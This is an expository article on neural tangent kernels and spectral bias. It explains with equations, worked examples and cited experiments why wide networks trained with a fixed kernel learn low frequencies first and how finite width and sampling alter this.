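# Neural tangent kernels and network bandwidth: when trained networks act as low-pass filters, and when learning changes the filter

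## Frequencies, kernels and wide networks

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a function of two inputs that describes how training a neural network on one of them changes the network's output at the other. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced it and proved that it hardly changes during training in very wide networks. Training such a network then amounts to regression with a fixed kernel, a much older statistical method. As a result, the network typically learns slow (low-frequency) variations in its data much sooner than fast ones, which it may never learn in practice. Many real networks learn in the same order, but their kernels usually change during training, so it is not obvious how much of their behaviour the fixed kernel explains.

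A neural network is a function $f(x;\theta)$ of an input $x$, with adjustable weights $\theta$. Its units are arranged in layers, and each unit applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation, to a weighted sum of the previous layer's values. The number of units in a layer is its width. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to reduce a loss, which measures the error on the training examples. Gradient descent, the basic method, moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, by an amount proportional to a learning rate.

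### Fourier modes and low-pass filters

A Fourier mode is a single sine or cosine wave, and any reasonable function is a weighted sum of such waves. In a plot of brightness along one row of pixels in a photograph, the gradual change from bright sky to dark hillside comes from waves with long periods, and the slats of a fence come from waves that rise and fall every few pixels. Blurring the photograph preserves the gradual change but blends the slats into grey. Blurring is a low-pass filter, an operation that keeps the slow variations of a signal and removes or weakens the fast ones. The filter's bandwidth is the range of frequencies it lets through.

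A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The weights, as a function $g$ of distance, form a kernel. As Belis, Bowles and colleagues (2026) explain in *Spectral methods*, averaging with such a kernel is the same as multiplying the signal's Fourier coefficients by those of the kernel:

$$\widehat{f * g}(k) = \hat f(k)\,\hat g(k).$$

Each mode keeps its frequency $k$, and only its size changes. If $g$ is a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, then $\hat g(k) = e^{-2\pi^2 s^2 k^2}$. With $s = 0.01$, a mode with 5 cycles per unit length keeps 95% of its size and a mode with 50 cycles keeps less than 1%. With $s = 0.1$, the 5-cycle mode also drops below 1%. A kernel that is wide in space therefore has a narrow bandwidth. Here "bandwidth" always refers to frequency, but statisticians often use it for $s$ itself, which reverses the meaning.

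Sampling sets a separate limit, because evenly spaced samples determine frequencies only up to half the sampling rate, the Nyquist frequency. A wave above that frequency passes through the same sample points as some slower wave, so the data fit both equally well.

### Kernel regression

More generally, a kernel $K(x,x')$ is a function that gives a number for the similarity of two inputs. Kernel regression uses it to predict the value at a new input $x$ as a weighted sum of the training labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$:

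$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i(x)\,y_i, \qquad \big(a_1(x),\dots,a_n(x)\big) = K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}.$$

The row $K(x,X)$ lists the similarity of $x$ to each training input. The inverse of the matrix $K(X,X)$ corrects for training inputs that resemble one another and makes the prediction agree with every training label. The coefficients $a_i(x)$ depend on the inputs and the kernel but not on the labels, so the method cannot adapt its measure of similarity to the task.

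An eigenfunction $\varphi$ of a kernel $K$ is a pattern that the kernel only rescales. Averaging $K(x,x')\varphi(x')$ over the inputs $x'$ gives $\lambda\varphi(x)$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. If the inputs lie evenly around a circle and the kernel depends only on the distance between them, the eigenfunctions are the Fourier modes and the eigenvalues are the kernel's Fourier coefficients, as with the blur. In training, the eigenvalue sets how fast the network learns the corresponding pattern.

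### The neural tangent kernel

The NTK is the inner product of the network's gradients at two inputs:

$$K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta).$$

Its meaning follows from a single training step. With squared loss, $\tfrac12\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2$, a step of gradient descent on example $x_i$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta\,\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)\nabla_\theta f(x_i)$. To first order, the output at any other input $x$ then changes by

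$$\Delta f(x) = -\eta\,K(x,x_i)\,\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big).$$

If the outputs at $x$ and $x_i$ respond to the same weights in the same way, the kernel is large and a correction at $x_i$ also moves the output at $x$ in the same direction. If the gradients of the two outputs with respect to the weights are perpendicular, the correction has no effect at $x$.

The gradients depend on the weights, so the kernel of an actual network depends on its random starting point and changes as the weights move. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, call the kernel of a finite network, at the start or at any later step, the empirical NTK. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) point out in *On the linearity of large non-linear models* that the kernel is constant exactly when the model is linear in its weights, $f(x) = w\cdot\phi(x) + f_0(x)$. Such a model can still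 be very nonlinear in its input.

### Why the kernel of a wide network stays constant

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved that as a network's hidden layers grow infinitely wide, its NTK at the start of training converges to a deterministic kernel, which is the same for every random draw of the weights. They also proved that, in this limit, the kernel stays constant throughout training.

Liu and colleagues work with a small network that shows the reason. It has one input, one hidden layer of $m$ units and fixed output weights $v_i = \pm 1$:

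$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^m v_i\,\sigma(w_i x), \qquad K(x,x') = x x'\,\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \sigma'(w_i x)\,\sigma'(w_i x').$$

The kernel is an average over $m$ independent units, so by the law of large numbers its random variation disappears as $m$ grows. During training each weight moves by an amount of order $1/\sqrt m$, which barely changes any term of the average. The output still changes by an amount that does not vanish as $m$ grows, because $m$ units each contribute a change of order $1/\sqrt m \times 1/\sqrt m = 1/m$.

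For deeper networks Jacot and colleagues compute the limiting kernel layer by layer,

$$\Theta^{(\ell+1)} = \Theta^{(\ell)}\,\dot\Sigma^{(\ell+1)} + \Sigma^{(\ell+1)},$$

where $\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}$ is the covariance of the random network's outputs at the two inputs and $\dot\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}$ is the matching average for the derivative of the activation. The last term comes from training the final layer and the first from training the layers below it. The result depends only on the depth, the activation and the variance of the initial weights (together with the scale of the bias terms), and not on the labels.

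When many infinitely wide networks are trained to convergence with squared loss from different random starts, the average of their predictions is kernel regression with the NTK. An individual network differs from this average by a random remainder of its initial output, and this remainder is zero at the training points.

Experiments from the same years show finite networks approaching the limit as they get wider. Jacot and colleagues trained four-layer networks of width 500 and 10,000 for 200 steps. The kernel visibly "inflated" in the narrower network but stayed almost fixed in the wider one. Lee and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of handwritten digits for about 131,000 steps and found that the relative change in the kernel was roughly inversely proportional to the width. They also trained a convolutional residual network with 1,024 channels on all 50,000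 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and its outputs stayed close to those of its linear approximation.

The constancy theorem needs several conditions, and practical training often breaks at least one of them.

- **Parametrisation.** Jacot and colleagues divide each layer's weighted sum by the square root of the preceding layer's width. Lee and colleagues extended the result to the standard parametrisation, where the learning rate has to shrink as the width grows.
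- **Small steps.** The original proof treats training as continuous in time. For ordinary gradient descent with squared loss, Lee and colleagues require a learning rate below $2/(\lambda_{\min}+\lambda_{\max})$, where the two $\lambda$s are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the limiting kernel's matrix on the training data.
- **A bounded training signal.** The error, added up over the whole of training, must not grow with the width. Squared loss satisfies this because the error only falls.
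- **Architecture.** Liu and colleagues show that the kernel need not stay constant if the output layer is nonlinear, or if one of the layers in between is a narrow bottleneck, however wide the others are.

The original proof also assumes a smooth activation, but Jacot and colleagues doubted that smoothness was strictly necessary and used a non-smooth activation in their experiments.

Whether the kernel stays fixed depends on the loss more than the early papers suggested. Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the network's outputs grow in the right direction, so the weights never settle. Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, proved that with this loss and unlimited training time, the empirical NTK of a fully connected or residual network moves away from the limiting kernel by an amount that extra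 width does not remove. Their result holds the width fixed while training continues forever. If the training time is fixed instead, the cross-entropy signal is bounded too, since no example's error exceeds 1, and the 2018 theorem still applies. The fixed kernel is therefore best justified for regression with squared loss, and for classification only early in training.

### Lazy training and feature learning

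Lazy training, also known as the kernel regime, is training in which the weights move so little that the NTK stays almost constant. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) introduced the term for training in which a model behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights, and showed that lazy training does not require great width. If the output of almost any model is multiplied by a large factor $\alpha$, with the initial output set to zero, the weights need to move only about $1/\alpha$ as far to fit the data. Large initial weights can have the same effect.

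Liu and colleagues object that this is not what happens in the wide networks of the original theorem. The output of those networks is not rescaled and does not start at zero. As width grows, the curvature of the output as a function of the weights shrinks, but the total distance travelled by the weight vector does not, even though each weight moves very little. They seem right about why the kernel stays constant, but this changes little for predicting what a network learns, since a constant kernel leads to the same regression either way.

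In feature learning, or the rich regime, the weights move enough during training to change the NTK. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes the kernel in this regime as evolving towards the target function. Kernel alignment is the more specific term for when the kernel's leading eigenfunctions turn towards the target.

Whether training is lazy in an infinitely wide network depends on how the initial weights and learning rates scale with width. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, classified these scalings and found that the infinite limits fall into a kernel regime and a feature-learning regime. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, reduces the choice of scaling to one number, the richness $r$. In a network of width $n$, training changes the vector of hidden activations by order $n^r$. At $r=0$ each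 activation changes by about $1/\sqrt n$, and training is lazy. At $r=1/2$ the change in each activation does not shrink with width, and training is rich. Networks of finite width, including most practical ones, lie on a continuous scale between these two behaviours.

The definition of feature learning is not entirely settled. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) proposes a definition of features under which they evolve even in the lazy regime, by adding up the vanishingly small changes in many units. Under the definition above, a network whose kernel stays constant learns no features, even if its individual units change slightly.

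### The first observations of spectral bias

Spectral bias, also called the frequency principle, is the tendency of networks to learn the low-frequency parts of a target before the high-frequency parts. Two groups reported it independently in the summer of 2018, around the time the NTK appeared.

In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (posted in 2018, published in 2019), Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues trained a network to fit a sum of ten sine waves on the interval from 0 to 1, with frequencies 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50. The network had six layers with 256 units each and used the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero. They trained it on 200 evenly spaced samples for 80,000 steps of Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, using all the samples in every step. Every 100 steps, they computed the Fourier transform of the network's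 output. On average over ten runs, the low frequencies reached their target amplitudes before the high ones.

The network learned the waves in the same order when their amplitudes rose with frequency, from 0.1 for the slowest to 1 for the fastest, so it was not simply correcting its largest errors first. The sampling was also fine enough to capture every wave, since 200 points on a unit interval give a Nyquist frequency of about 100, twice the highest frequency in the target.

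A network like this one, which maps a position to a value, is called a coordinate network, or implicit neural representation. Larger ones store a picture by mapping each pixel's coordinates to its colour, and spectral bias blurs the picture. Sinusoidal networks, which use sine activations, are one remedy. The best known is SIREN, which has a parameter ω that scales the input frequencies.

Rahaman and colleagues examined the bias toward low frequencies in two further experiments. In the first, they added a wave as noise to the labels of handwritten digits. Low-frequency noise worsened performance on held-out images. With high-frequency noise, the error on those images dipped early in training, when the network had fitted the true labels but not yet the noise. In the second, they defined a one-dimensional signal along a flower-shaped curve in the plane. The network learned the signal's high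 frequencies sooner when the curve had more petals, because a function that varies slowly across the plane can vary quickly along a winding curve. The bias therefore depends on frequency in the network's input space.

In *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain*, Xu, Zhang and Xiao (2018) trained a network with smooth tanh activations on 600 samples of $\sin x + 2\sin 3x + 3\sin 5x$, rounded to the nearest multiple of 2. The network learned the highest-frequency wave last, even though it had the largest amplitude. They found the same order on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, though there they measured frequency only along the direction in which the images vary most. With very large initial weights, the order was no longer clear, and the network fitted the training points but fluctuated wildly between them.

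A fixed kernel could explain why these networks learned low frequencies first, if its eigenfunctions resemble Fourier modes and its eigenvalues fall with frequency. But neither experiment meets the conditions of the constancy theorem. The networks had at most 256 units per layer and were trained with Adam, and in the experiment by Rahaman and colleagues the weights grew as the higher frequencies appeared. This leaves open whether a fixed kernel accounts for the order in which these networks learned, and what happens to the filter when the kernel changes.

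## How a fixed kernel filters a target during training

If the kernel stays fixed, a single linear equation describes all of training. Its solution gives the share of each frequency the network has learned at any moment.

### The decay formula

Let the loss be the average of $\tfrac12\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2$ over $n$ training examples, and let the steps of gradient descent become so small that training runs continuously. The name for this idealisation is gradient flow, and its time $t$ corresponds to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Adding up the effects of all the examples on the output at $x$ gives

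$$\frac{d f_t(x)}{dt} = -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n K(x,x_i)\,\big(f_t(x_i)-y_i\big).$$

At the training inputs, this becomes an equation for the errors alone. Write $r_t$ for the list of the $n$ errors $f_t(x_i)-y_i$, and $K$ for the matrix $K(X,X)$:

$$\frac{dr_t}{dt} = -\frac1n K\,r_t.$$

Every error influences all the others through $K$, but the eigenvectors of the matrix separate them. An eigenvector $v_j$, with $\tfrac1n K v_j = \lambda_j v_j$, is the counterpart of an eigenfunction on the training inputs. The $n$ eigenvectors are perpendicular to one another, so any list of errors is a weighted sum of them, $r_t=\sum_j c_j(t)\,v_j$, and each weight follows its own equation:

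$$\frac{dc_j}{dt} = -\lambda_j c_j, \qquad c_j(t) = e^{-\lambda_j t}\,c_j(0).$$

Jacot and colleagues derived this solution. If the network's output starts at zero, the initial error is the whole target, and after time $t$ the network has learned a fraction $1-e^{-\lambda_j t}$ of component $j$. No component affects how fast another is learned. A random starting output adds a second term, which fades at the same rates on the training inputs. To avoid this term, one can subtract the output of a copy with the same starting weights and train both networks.

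For ordinary gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, Lee and colleagues give the corresponding fraction learned after $s$ steps as $1-(1-\eta\lambda_j)^s$. The two formulas nearly agree when $\eta\lambda_j$ is small. When $\eta\lambda_j$ exceeds 2, the error in component $j$ grows with every step, so the largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate for all components.

Predictions at new inputs follow from the same solution. With a zero starting output,

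$$f_t(x) = K(x,X)\,K^{-1}\big(I-e^{-Kt/n}\big)\,y,$$

where $e^{-Kt/n}$ is the matrix with eigenvectors $v_j$ and eigenvalues $e^{-\lambda_j t}$. *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives this formula for the average output of infinitely wide networks with random starting weights. Apart from the bracket, it is ordinary kernel regression. Stopping at time $t$ is therefore the same as filtering the labels first and then running kernel regression on the filtered labels. Written component by component, the prediction is

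$$f_t(x) = \sum_{j=1}^n \big(1-e^{-\lambda_j t}\big)\,(v_j\cdot y)\,\varphi_j(x), \qquad \varphi_j(x) = \frac{1}{n\lambda_j}K(x,X)\,v_j.$$

The function $\varphi_j$ extends the pattern $v_j$ from the training inputs to all other inputs. Training time determines how much of $\varphi_j$ the network has learned, but does not change the shape of $\varphi_j$ between the training inputs.

### A worked example on the circle

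Take evenly and densely spaced data on a circle and a kernel that depends only on distance, so that the eigenfunctions are the Fourier modes, with mode $k$ completing $k$ cycles around the circle. Suppose also that $\lambda_k = 1/k^2$, which is close to the spectrum of a simple ReLU network. The fraction of mode $k$ learned by time $t$ is $1-e^{-t/k^2}$:

| Training time | Mode 5 | Mode 10 | Mode 20 | Mode 40 |
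|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98% | 63% | 22% | 6% |
| 400 | over 99% | 98% | 63% | 22% |
| 1,600 | over 99% | over 99% | 98% | 63% |

Each row repeats the one above it, shifted to twice the frequency. If we define the cutoff as the mode of which the network has learned 63%, the cutoff is $k=\sqrt t$, so training for four times as long doubles the bandwidth.

Duraisamy (2026), in *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs*, gives a general version of this cutoff. For eigenvalues that fall as $k^{-\alpha}$, the highest mode whose remaining error is at most a fraction $\epsilon$ is approximately

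$$k_{\max}(t,\epsilon) \approx \left(\frac{t}{\ln(1/\epsilon)}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha=2$, ten times the bandwidth takes about 100 times as many steps. Raising the learning rate does not avoid this increase, because the largest eigenvalue in the example is 1 and the learning rate must therefore stay below 2. Even near that limit, learning 99% of a high mode $k$ takes at least about $2.3k^2$ steps, which is 23,000 steps for mode 100.

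The filter also cuts off gradually. Far above the cutoff, the learned fraction of mode $k$ is about $t/k^2$, so at $t=100$ the network has learned about 1% of mode 100. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 0.01 of the circumference keeps about as much of mode 5 as the network learns, but only about three billionths of mode 100.

### Late, never or smooth

Calling a network a low-pass filter can mean that it learns high frequencies late, that it never learns them within a realistic budget, or that the function it learns is smooth between the samples. The first claim follows from the decay formula whenever the eigenvalues fall with frequency. The other two need further conditions, because a network can learn high frequencies late and still eventually fit every label.

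A kernel is positive definite if the matrix $K(X,X)$ has only positive eigenvalues for any set of distinct inputs. In that case, every factor $e^{-\lambda_j t}$ shrinks to zero, and the network eventually fits all the training labels, even random ones. Jacot and colleagues proved that the limiting NTK is positive definite for inputs on a sphere if the network has at least one hidden layer and its activation is not a polynomial. For a finite network with a frozen kernel, $K(X,X)$ cannot have more positive eigenvalues than the network has weights, so fitting arbitrary labels requires at least as many weights as examples.

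Filtering of the training labels is therefore temporary. Jacot and colleagues saw this as a reason to stop training early, since components with small eigenvalues are typically noisier. But stopping early also removes any real high-frequency structure in the target, because the formula is the same for noise and real detail.

Whether the network learns a high frequency in a realistic training time depends on the number of samples as well as the kernel. With $n$ evenly spaced points on the circle, and again $\lambda_k=1/k^2$, the fastest pattern the samples can represent is labels that alternate between $+1$ and $-1$. Its eigenvalue in the matrix $\tfrac1n K$ is $\pi^2/n^2$, the sum of the eigenvalues of all the waves that produce this pattern at the samples. With 20 samples, the network has fitted 92% of the pattern by $t=100$. With 1,000 samples, it has fitted only 0.1% by then and would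 reach 99% at about $t=467{,}000$.

Duraisamy measured the delay in learning higher frequencies in a network with four layers, 128 hidden units and tanh activations. The target was a sum of four sine waves of equal amplitude, with frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 15. The eigenvalues of the network's NTK fell almost exactly as $1/k^2$, where $k$ is the frequency, which predicts that the wave with frequency 15 takes about 225 times as long to learn as the wave with frequency 1. It took 158 times as many steps, so the prediction had the right order of magnitude but was about 40% too high.

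Duraisamy is mainly concerned with networks that replace numerical solvers in physics. In a turbulent flow, the highest relevant frequency can be 10,000 times the lowest, which implies that it takes 100 million times as long to learn. As long as the kernel stays the same, the network will in practice never learn the highest frequencies of such a target.

Smoothness between samples comes from the functions $\varphi_j$, not from more training. For example, let the target be a cosine wave of frequency 25, and let the network be trained on its values at only 20 evenly spaced points. The Nyquist frequency is 10, and at these points the wave has the same values as a wave of frequency 5. With $\lambda_k=1/k^2$, the network fits 99% of the labels by $t=100$. It converges to a triangle wave that joins neighbouring samples with straight lines. The components of this triangle wave at frequencies 5,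 15 and 25 have amplitudes 0.81, 0.09 and 0.03. The training error goes to zero, but 97% of the true wave's amplitude is still missing however long training continues.

Many functions agree with the labels, and training with a fixed kernel from a zero start converges to the one with the smallest value of $\sum_k c_k^2/\lambda_k$, where $c_k$ is the size of mode $k$. High-frequency modes have small eigenvalues, so they add more to this sum than low-frequency modes of the same size. If the eigenvalues fell by only a few per cent between mode 1 and mode 10,000, the network would still learn low frequencies slightly earlier, but it would fit the 20 labels with a narrow spike at each sample and stay close to zero in between. The eigenvalues must therefore fall fast enough for the fit to be smooth, even though any decrease makes the network learn low frequencies first.

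There is evidence that real architectures meet this condition in one dimension. *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks* (Bowman and Montúfar, 2022) cites work by Williams and colleagues and by Jin and Montúfar showing that ReLU networks with a single input are biased towards smooth interpolation in the kernel regime.

### Random samples

For a fixed kernel, the decay formula is exact under gradient flow for any number of samples and any network width, but both affect the eigenvectors and eigenvalues in the formula. Random samples on the circle are unevenly spaced, and the kernel of a finite network with random weights does not depend only on distance. Either condition prevents the Fourier modes from being exact eigenfunctions.

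*Training Dynamics of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Kalvankar, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, examines the two disturbances separately. The model is a ReLU network with one hidden layer and inputs on the unit circle. With infinite width and unlimited data, its kernel has eigenvalues of about 0.55 for the constant mode, 0.35 for mode 1, 0.079 for mode 2 and 0.011 for mode 3. At higher frequencies they are close to $1/(\pi^2k^2)$. Except at the lowest modes, this is the spectrum of the worked example scaled down, so learning is slower. The lowest modes have larger eigenvalues relative to the rest than in that example, which increases their lead during training.

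Kalvankar first kept the infinitely wide network's kernel and replaced the continuous circle with $n$ random points. On average over the random draws, the rate of mode $k$ becomes

$$\lambda_k^{(n)} = \Big(1-\frac1n\Big)\lambda_k + \frac{K(x,x)}{n}.$$

The last term appears because the kernel also compares each training point with itself. In this model $K(x,x)=1.5$ everywhere on the circle, so every mode gains about $1.5/n$. This barely changes the rate of the constant mode, but with 128 samples the gain is 0.012, which doubles the rate of mode 3. With 4,096 samples, it still increases the rate of mode 7 by about a sixth.

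Random sampling also mixes the modes, so an error in one leaks into others. Kalvankar proved that, for any fixed set of low frequencies, the deviations from the corrected formula shrink as $n^{-1/2}$, up to a logarithmic factor. In simulations with 4,096 points, the errors closely followed the predicted exponentials for the first 200 steps. Over 2,000 steps, the curves for the higher frequencies began to depart from the prediction, because once a mode's own error is small, even slight leakage from slower modes is large by comparison. The departure came early with 128 points and much later with 32,768.

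Kalvankar also tested whether the eigenvalues cause the differences in speed by dividing every low-frequency component by its predicted eigenvalue after each application of the kernel. If the theory is right, all these components should then decay at the same rate, and they nearly did. With 4,096 samples, the condition number, which measures the spread between the fastest and slowest rates, dropped from about 330 to 1.4. When the target also contained modes 10 and 12, which the correction did not cover, those two stayed near their initial size. The order of learning in these simulations therefore comes from the kernel's eigenvalues and not from low frequency itself. The simulations solve the fixed-kernel equation directly, so they do not show whether a trained network would respond the same way.

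### Finite width with a frozen kernel

Kalvankar then returned to the continuous circle and used the kernel of a network with $m$ hidden units, fixed at its random initial weights. Kalvankar proved that, on a fixed set of low frequencies, this kernel's largest deviation from the infinite-width kernel shrinks as $m^{-1/2}$, again up to a logarithmic factor.

The theorem shows that the deviations shrink as width grows, but it guarantees little at practical widths. With Kalvankar's illustrative constant, the 95% bound at width 1,024 is about ten times the largest eigenvalue. The deviations measured over 100 random starts at each width were far smaller than the bound and also fell steadily as width grew.

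This disturbance affects high frequencies most, for two reasons. First, their eigenvalues are small, and the theorem bounds the absolute deviation. A deviation that is harmless next to an eigenvalue of 0.35 can be large next to one of 0.003. If the deviation were equally large at every frequency, the width would have to grow as $k^4$ to keep it at a fixed proportion of $\lambda_k$. This estimate is pessimistic because the theorem bounds only the worst case. Second, the eigenvalues of neighbouring high frequencies lie close together, so a small disturbance is enough to mix their eigenfunctions.

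Kalvankar's measurements fit this account. For each frequency, the thesis compares the plane spanned by the sine and cosine with the closest eigenfunctions of the frozen kernel. The match improved with width at every frequency and was generally worse at higher frequencies, although mode 2 matched better than the constant mode or mode 1. Some high-frequency eigenvalues were nearly correct even though their eigenfunctions were not. A pure wave at such a frequency is a blend of several eigenfunctions that are learned at different rates, so its error does not decay as a single exponential. The network still learns low frequencies first, but at high frequencies the filter no longer acts on each frequency separately.

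### Networks in training

In an actual network the kernel can also change during training, so any guarantee requires a network wide enough to keep it nearly constant. Jacot and colleagues tested the decay formula on 512 handwritten digits. They chose a target that differed from the network's starting output only along the kernel's second eigenvector, so the error should shrink exponentially without spreading to other components. Networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000 came closer to this behaviour as the width increased. The narrower ones learned faster than the formula predicts, possibly because their kernels grew during training.

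*Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of the formula for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and inputs on a sphere. After $T$ steps, the part of the training error along the leading eigenfunctions, down to eigenvalue $\lambda$, is at most $2(1-\lambda)^T$ times its initial size, plus a small remainder $\epsilon$. The theorem holds for any bounded labels, and the network need not be wide enough to fit all of them. A fairly narrow network can therefore learn the low-frequency components of a target even when it can't fit the high-frequency ones. The number of samples must grow as the inverse square of the gap between $\lambda$ and the next eigenvalue, so high frequencies, whose eigenvalues are closely spaced, are again harder to learn.

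To check the theorem, Cao and colleagues trained a network with 4,096 hidden units on 1,000 points on a sphere in ten dimensions. The target combined spherical harmonics of degrees 1, 2 and 4, which are the sphere's counterpart of Fourier modes, with degree corresponding to frequency. The network learned them in order of degree, even when the higher degrees had larger amplitudes, and the errors fell roughly exponentially. It also learned the lower degrees first for three uneven input distributions, for which spherical harmonics are no longer exact eigenfunctions. When the target contained many more components than they tracked, a few of the tracked errors did not fall steadily at the start, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the untracked components.

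That theorem covers the error at the training points, and the triangle wave shows how little this can reveal about the function between them. Bowman and Montúfar compared a finite network with the ideal of infinite width and unlimited data over the whole distribution of inputs. Their result covers deep networks with fully connected, convolutional or residual layers, but it requires a smooth activation and so excludes ReLU. Let $r_t$ be the network's error as a function of the input, $r^\infty_t$ the ideal error, and $P_k$ the projection onto the $k$ leading eigenfunctions. Up to a chosen stopping time $T$, and with high probability,

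$$\big\|P_k\,(r_t - r^\infty_t)\big\|^2 \le \left[\frac{1-e^{-\lambda_k t}}{\lambda_k}\right]^2\epsilon.$$

Up to logarithmic factors, a width of order $T^4/\epsilon^2$ and a sample size of order $T^2/\epsilon^2$ are enough. For a fixed stopping time $T$, the width can therefore grow in proportion to the number of samples, whereas earlier analyses typically required a higher power of that number.

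The bracket starts close to $t$ and rises towards $1/\lambda_k$, so the guarantee is weakest for small eigenvalues. Learning all components down to an eigenvalue $\lambda$ requires a stopping time of about $1/\lambda$. Bowman and Montúfar show that a width of order $\lambda^{-8}$ and a sample size of order $\lambda^{-6}$ then suffice for a fixed accuracy. If the eigenvalues fall as the inverse square of the frequency, doubling the bandwidth multiplies this width by 65,536 and the sample size by 4,096. Experiments by Cao and colleagues suggest that real networks need far less.

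The stopping time is the more serious limit, because the bound does not apply to training after it. Bowman and Montúfar acknowledge strong evidence that the kernel adapts to the target later in training, which is also when a fixed kernel would learn the high frequencies.

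## What sets how quickly the kernel's spectrum falls

The worked examples so far assumed the $1/k^2$ spectrum of a shallow ReLU network on the circle. How steeply the eigenvalues fall determines how much more training a network needs to gain bandwidth. This steepness depends on the network's activation, biases and depth, and on its inputs.

### Why the eigenfunctions are waves

The random starting weights of a standard network favour no direction in input space. Rotating every input by the same angle therefore leaves the infinitely wide network's kernel unchanged. On the unit circle, this means that the kernel depends only on the difference between two angles, $K(\theta,\theta')=\kappa(\theta-\theta')$. Applying it to $e^{ik\theta}$, which combines the cosine and sine waves of frequency $k$, and averaging over evenly spread inputs gives

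$$\int_0^{2\pi} \kappa(\theta-\theta')\,e^{ik\theta'}\,\frac{d\theta'}{2\pi} = e^{ik\theta}\int_0^{2\pi}\kappa(u)\,e^{-iku}\,\frac{du}{2\pi}.$$

The wave keeps its shape and is only multiplied by the factor on the right, its eigenvalue $\lambda_k$. The argument holds for any activation and depth, so changing either can change the eigenvalues but not the eigenfunctions.

The same symmetry argument applies on spheres. Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) use the Funk–Hecke theorem in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*. By this theorem, any kernel that depends only on the angle between two points has the spherical harmonics as its eigenfunctions, with one eigenvalue for each degree.

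### Where $1/k^2$ comes from

Kalvankar derives the kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, in which all weights and biases are trainable and the biases start at zero. For two inputs at an angle $\delta$ between 0 and $\pi$,

$$\kappa(\delta) = \underbrace{\frac{\sin\delta+(\pi-\delta)\cos\delta}{2\pi}}_{\text{output weights}} + \underbrace{\frac{\pi-\delta}{2\pi}\cos\delta}_{\text{input weights}} + \underbrace{\frac{\pi-\delta}{2\pi}}_{\text{biases}}.$$

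The fraction $(\pi-\delta)/2\pi$ is the probability that a random unit is active at both inputs. It falls linearly as the inputs move apart in either direction, which gives the kernel a corner at $\delta=0$.

This corner limits how fast the eigenvalues can fall. Integrating by parts twice gives

$$\lambda_k = \frac1\pi\int_0^\pi \kappa(\delta)\cos(k\delta)\,d\delta = \frac{(-1)^k\kappa'(\pi)-\kappa'(0)}{\pi k^2} - \frac{1}{\pi k^2}\int_0^\pi\kappa''(\delta)\cos(k\delta)\,d\delta.$$

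The last integral shrinks as $k$ grows, and the slopes are $\kappa'(0)=-1/\pi$ and $\kappa'(\pi)=0$, so $\lambda_k\approx 1/(\pi^2k^2)$. Kalvankar's exact values are $1/(\pi^2k^2)$ for odd $k\ge 3$ and $(k^2+3)/\big(\pi^2(k^2-1)^2\big)$ for even $k\ge 2$.

The corner comes from training the input weights and biases, whose gradients contain the derivative of ReLU, which jumps from 0 to 1. The gradient for an output weight contains ReLU itself, which has no jump, so its term in the kernel is flat at $\delta=0$. That term contributes $2/\big(\pi^2(k^2-1)^2\big)$ to the even modes, which falls roughly as $1/k^4$. If only the output weights were trained, an even mode with twice the frequency would take about 16 times as long to learn, instead of four times.

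### Testing the learning time

Basri and colleagues trained networks on one wave at a time and counted the passes through the data until the error fell to 5% of its starting value. They used 1,001 points on the circle and repeated the test with spherical harmonics on an ordinary sphere. The theory predicts that learning time grows as $k^2$ on the circle and about $k^3$ on the sphere.

| Network | Exponent on the circle | Exponent on the sphere |
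|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, no biases (even modes only) | 2.15 | 2.74 |
| One hidden layer, with biases | 1.94 | 2.87 |
| Five hidden layers, with biases | 1.94 | not tested |
| Ten hidden layers with skip connections | 2.11 | 3.13 |

The deeper networks had only 256 units per layer, so the exponents hold well outside the infinite-width limit. A network with skip connections trained with cross-entropy gave an exponent of 2.34. Basri and colleagues rescaled each predicted curve to fit the measurements, so they tested how learning time grows with frequency but not the absolute times. Very low frequencies also took slightly longer to learn than predicted. Since each target was a single wave, the experiment doesn't show whether learning one component speeds up or slows down learning another.

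### Bias terms

A network with one hidden layer and no biases cannot represent odd modes from 3 upwards. Each unit computes $\max(0,z)=\tfrac12(z+|z|)$, where $z=w\cdot x$ is a wave of frequency 1 around the circle. The absolute value $|z|$ is the same at opposite points, so it contains only even modes. A sum of these units therefore contains only mode 1 and the even modes, and the eigenvalues of modes 3, 5, 7 and so on are zero. Basri and colleagues proved the corresponding result for spheres.

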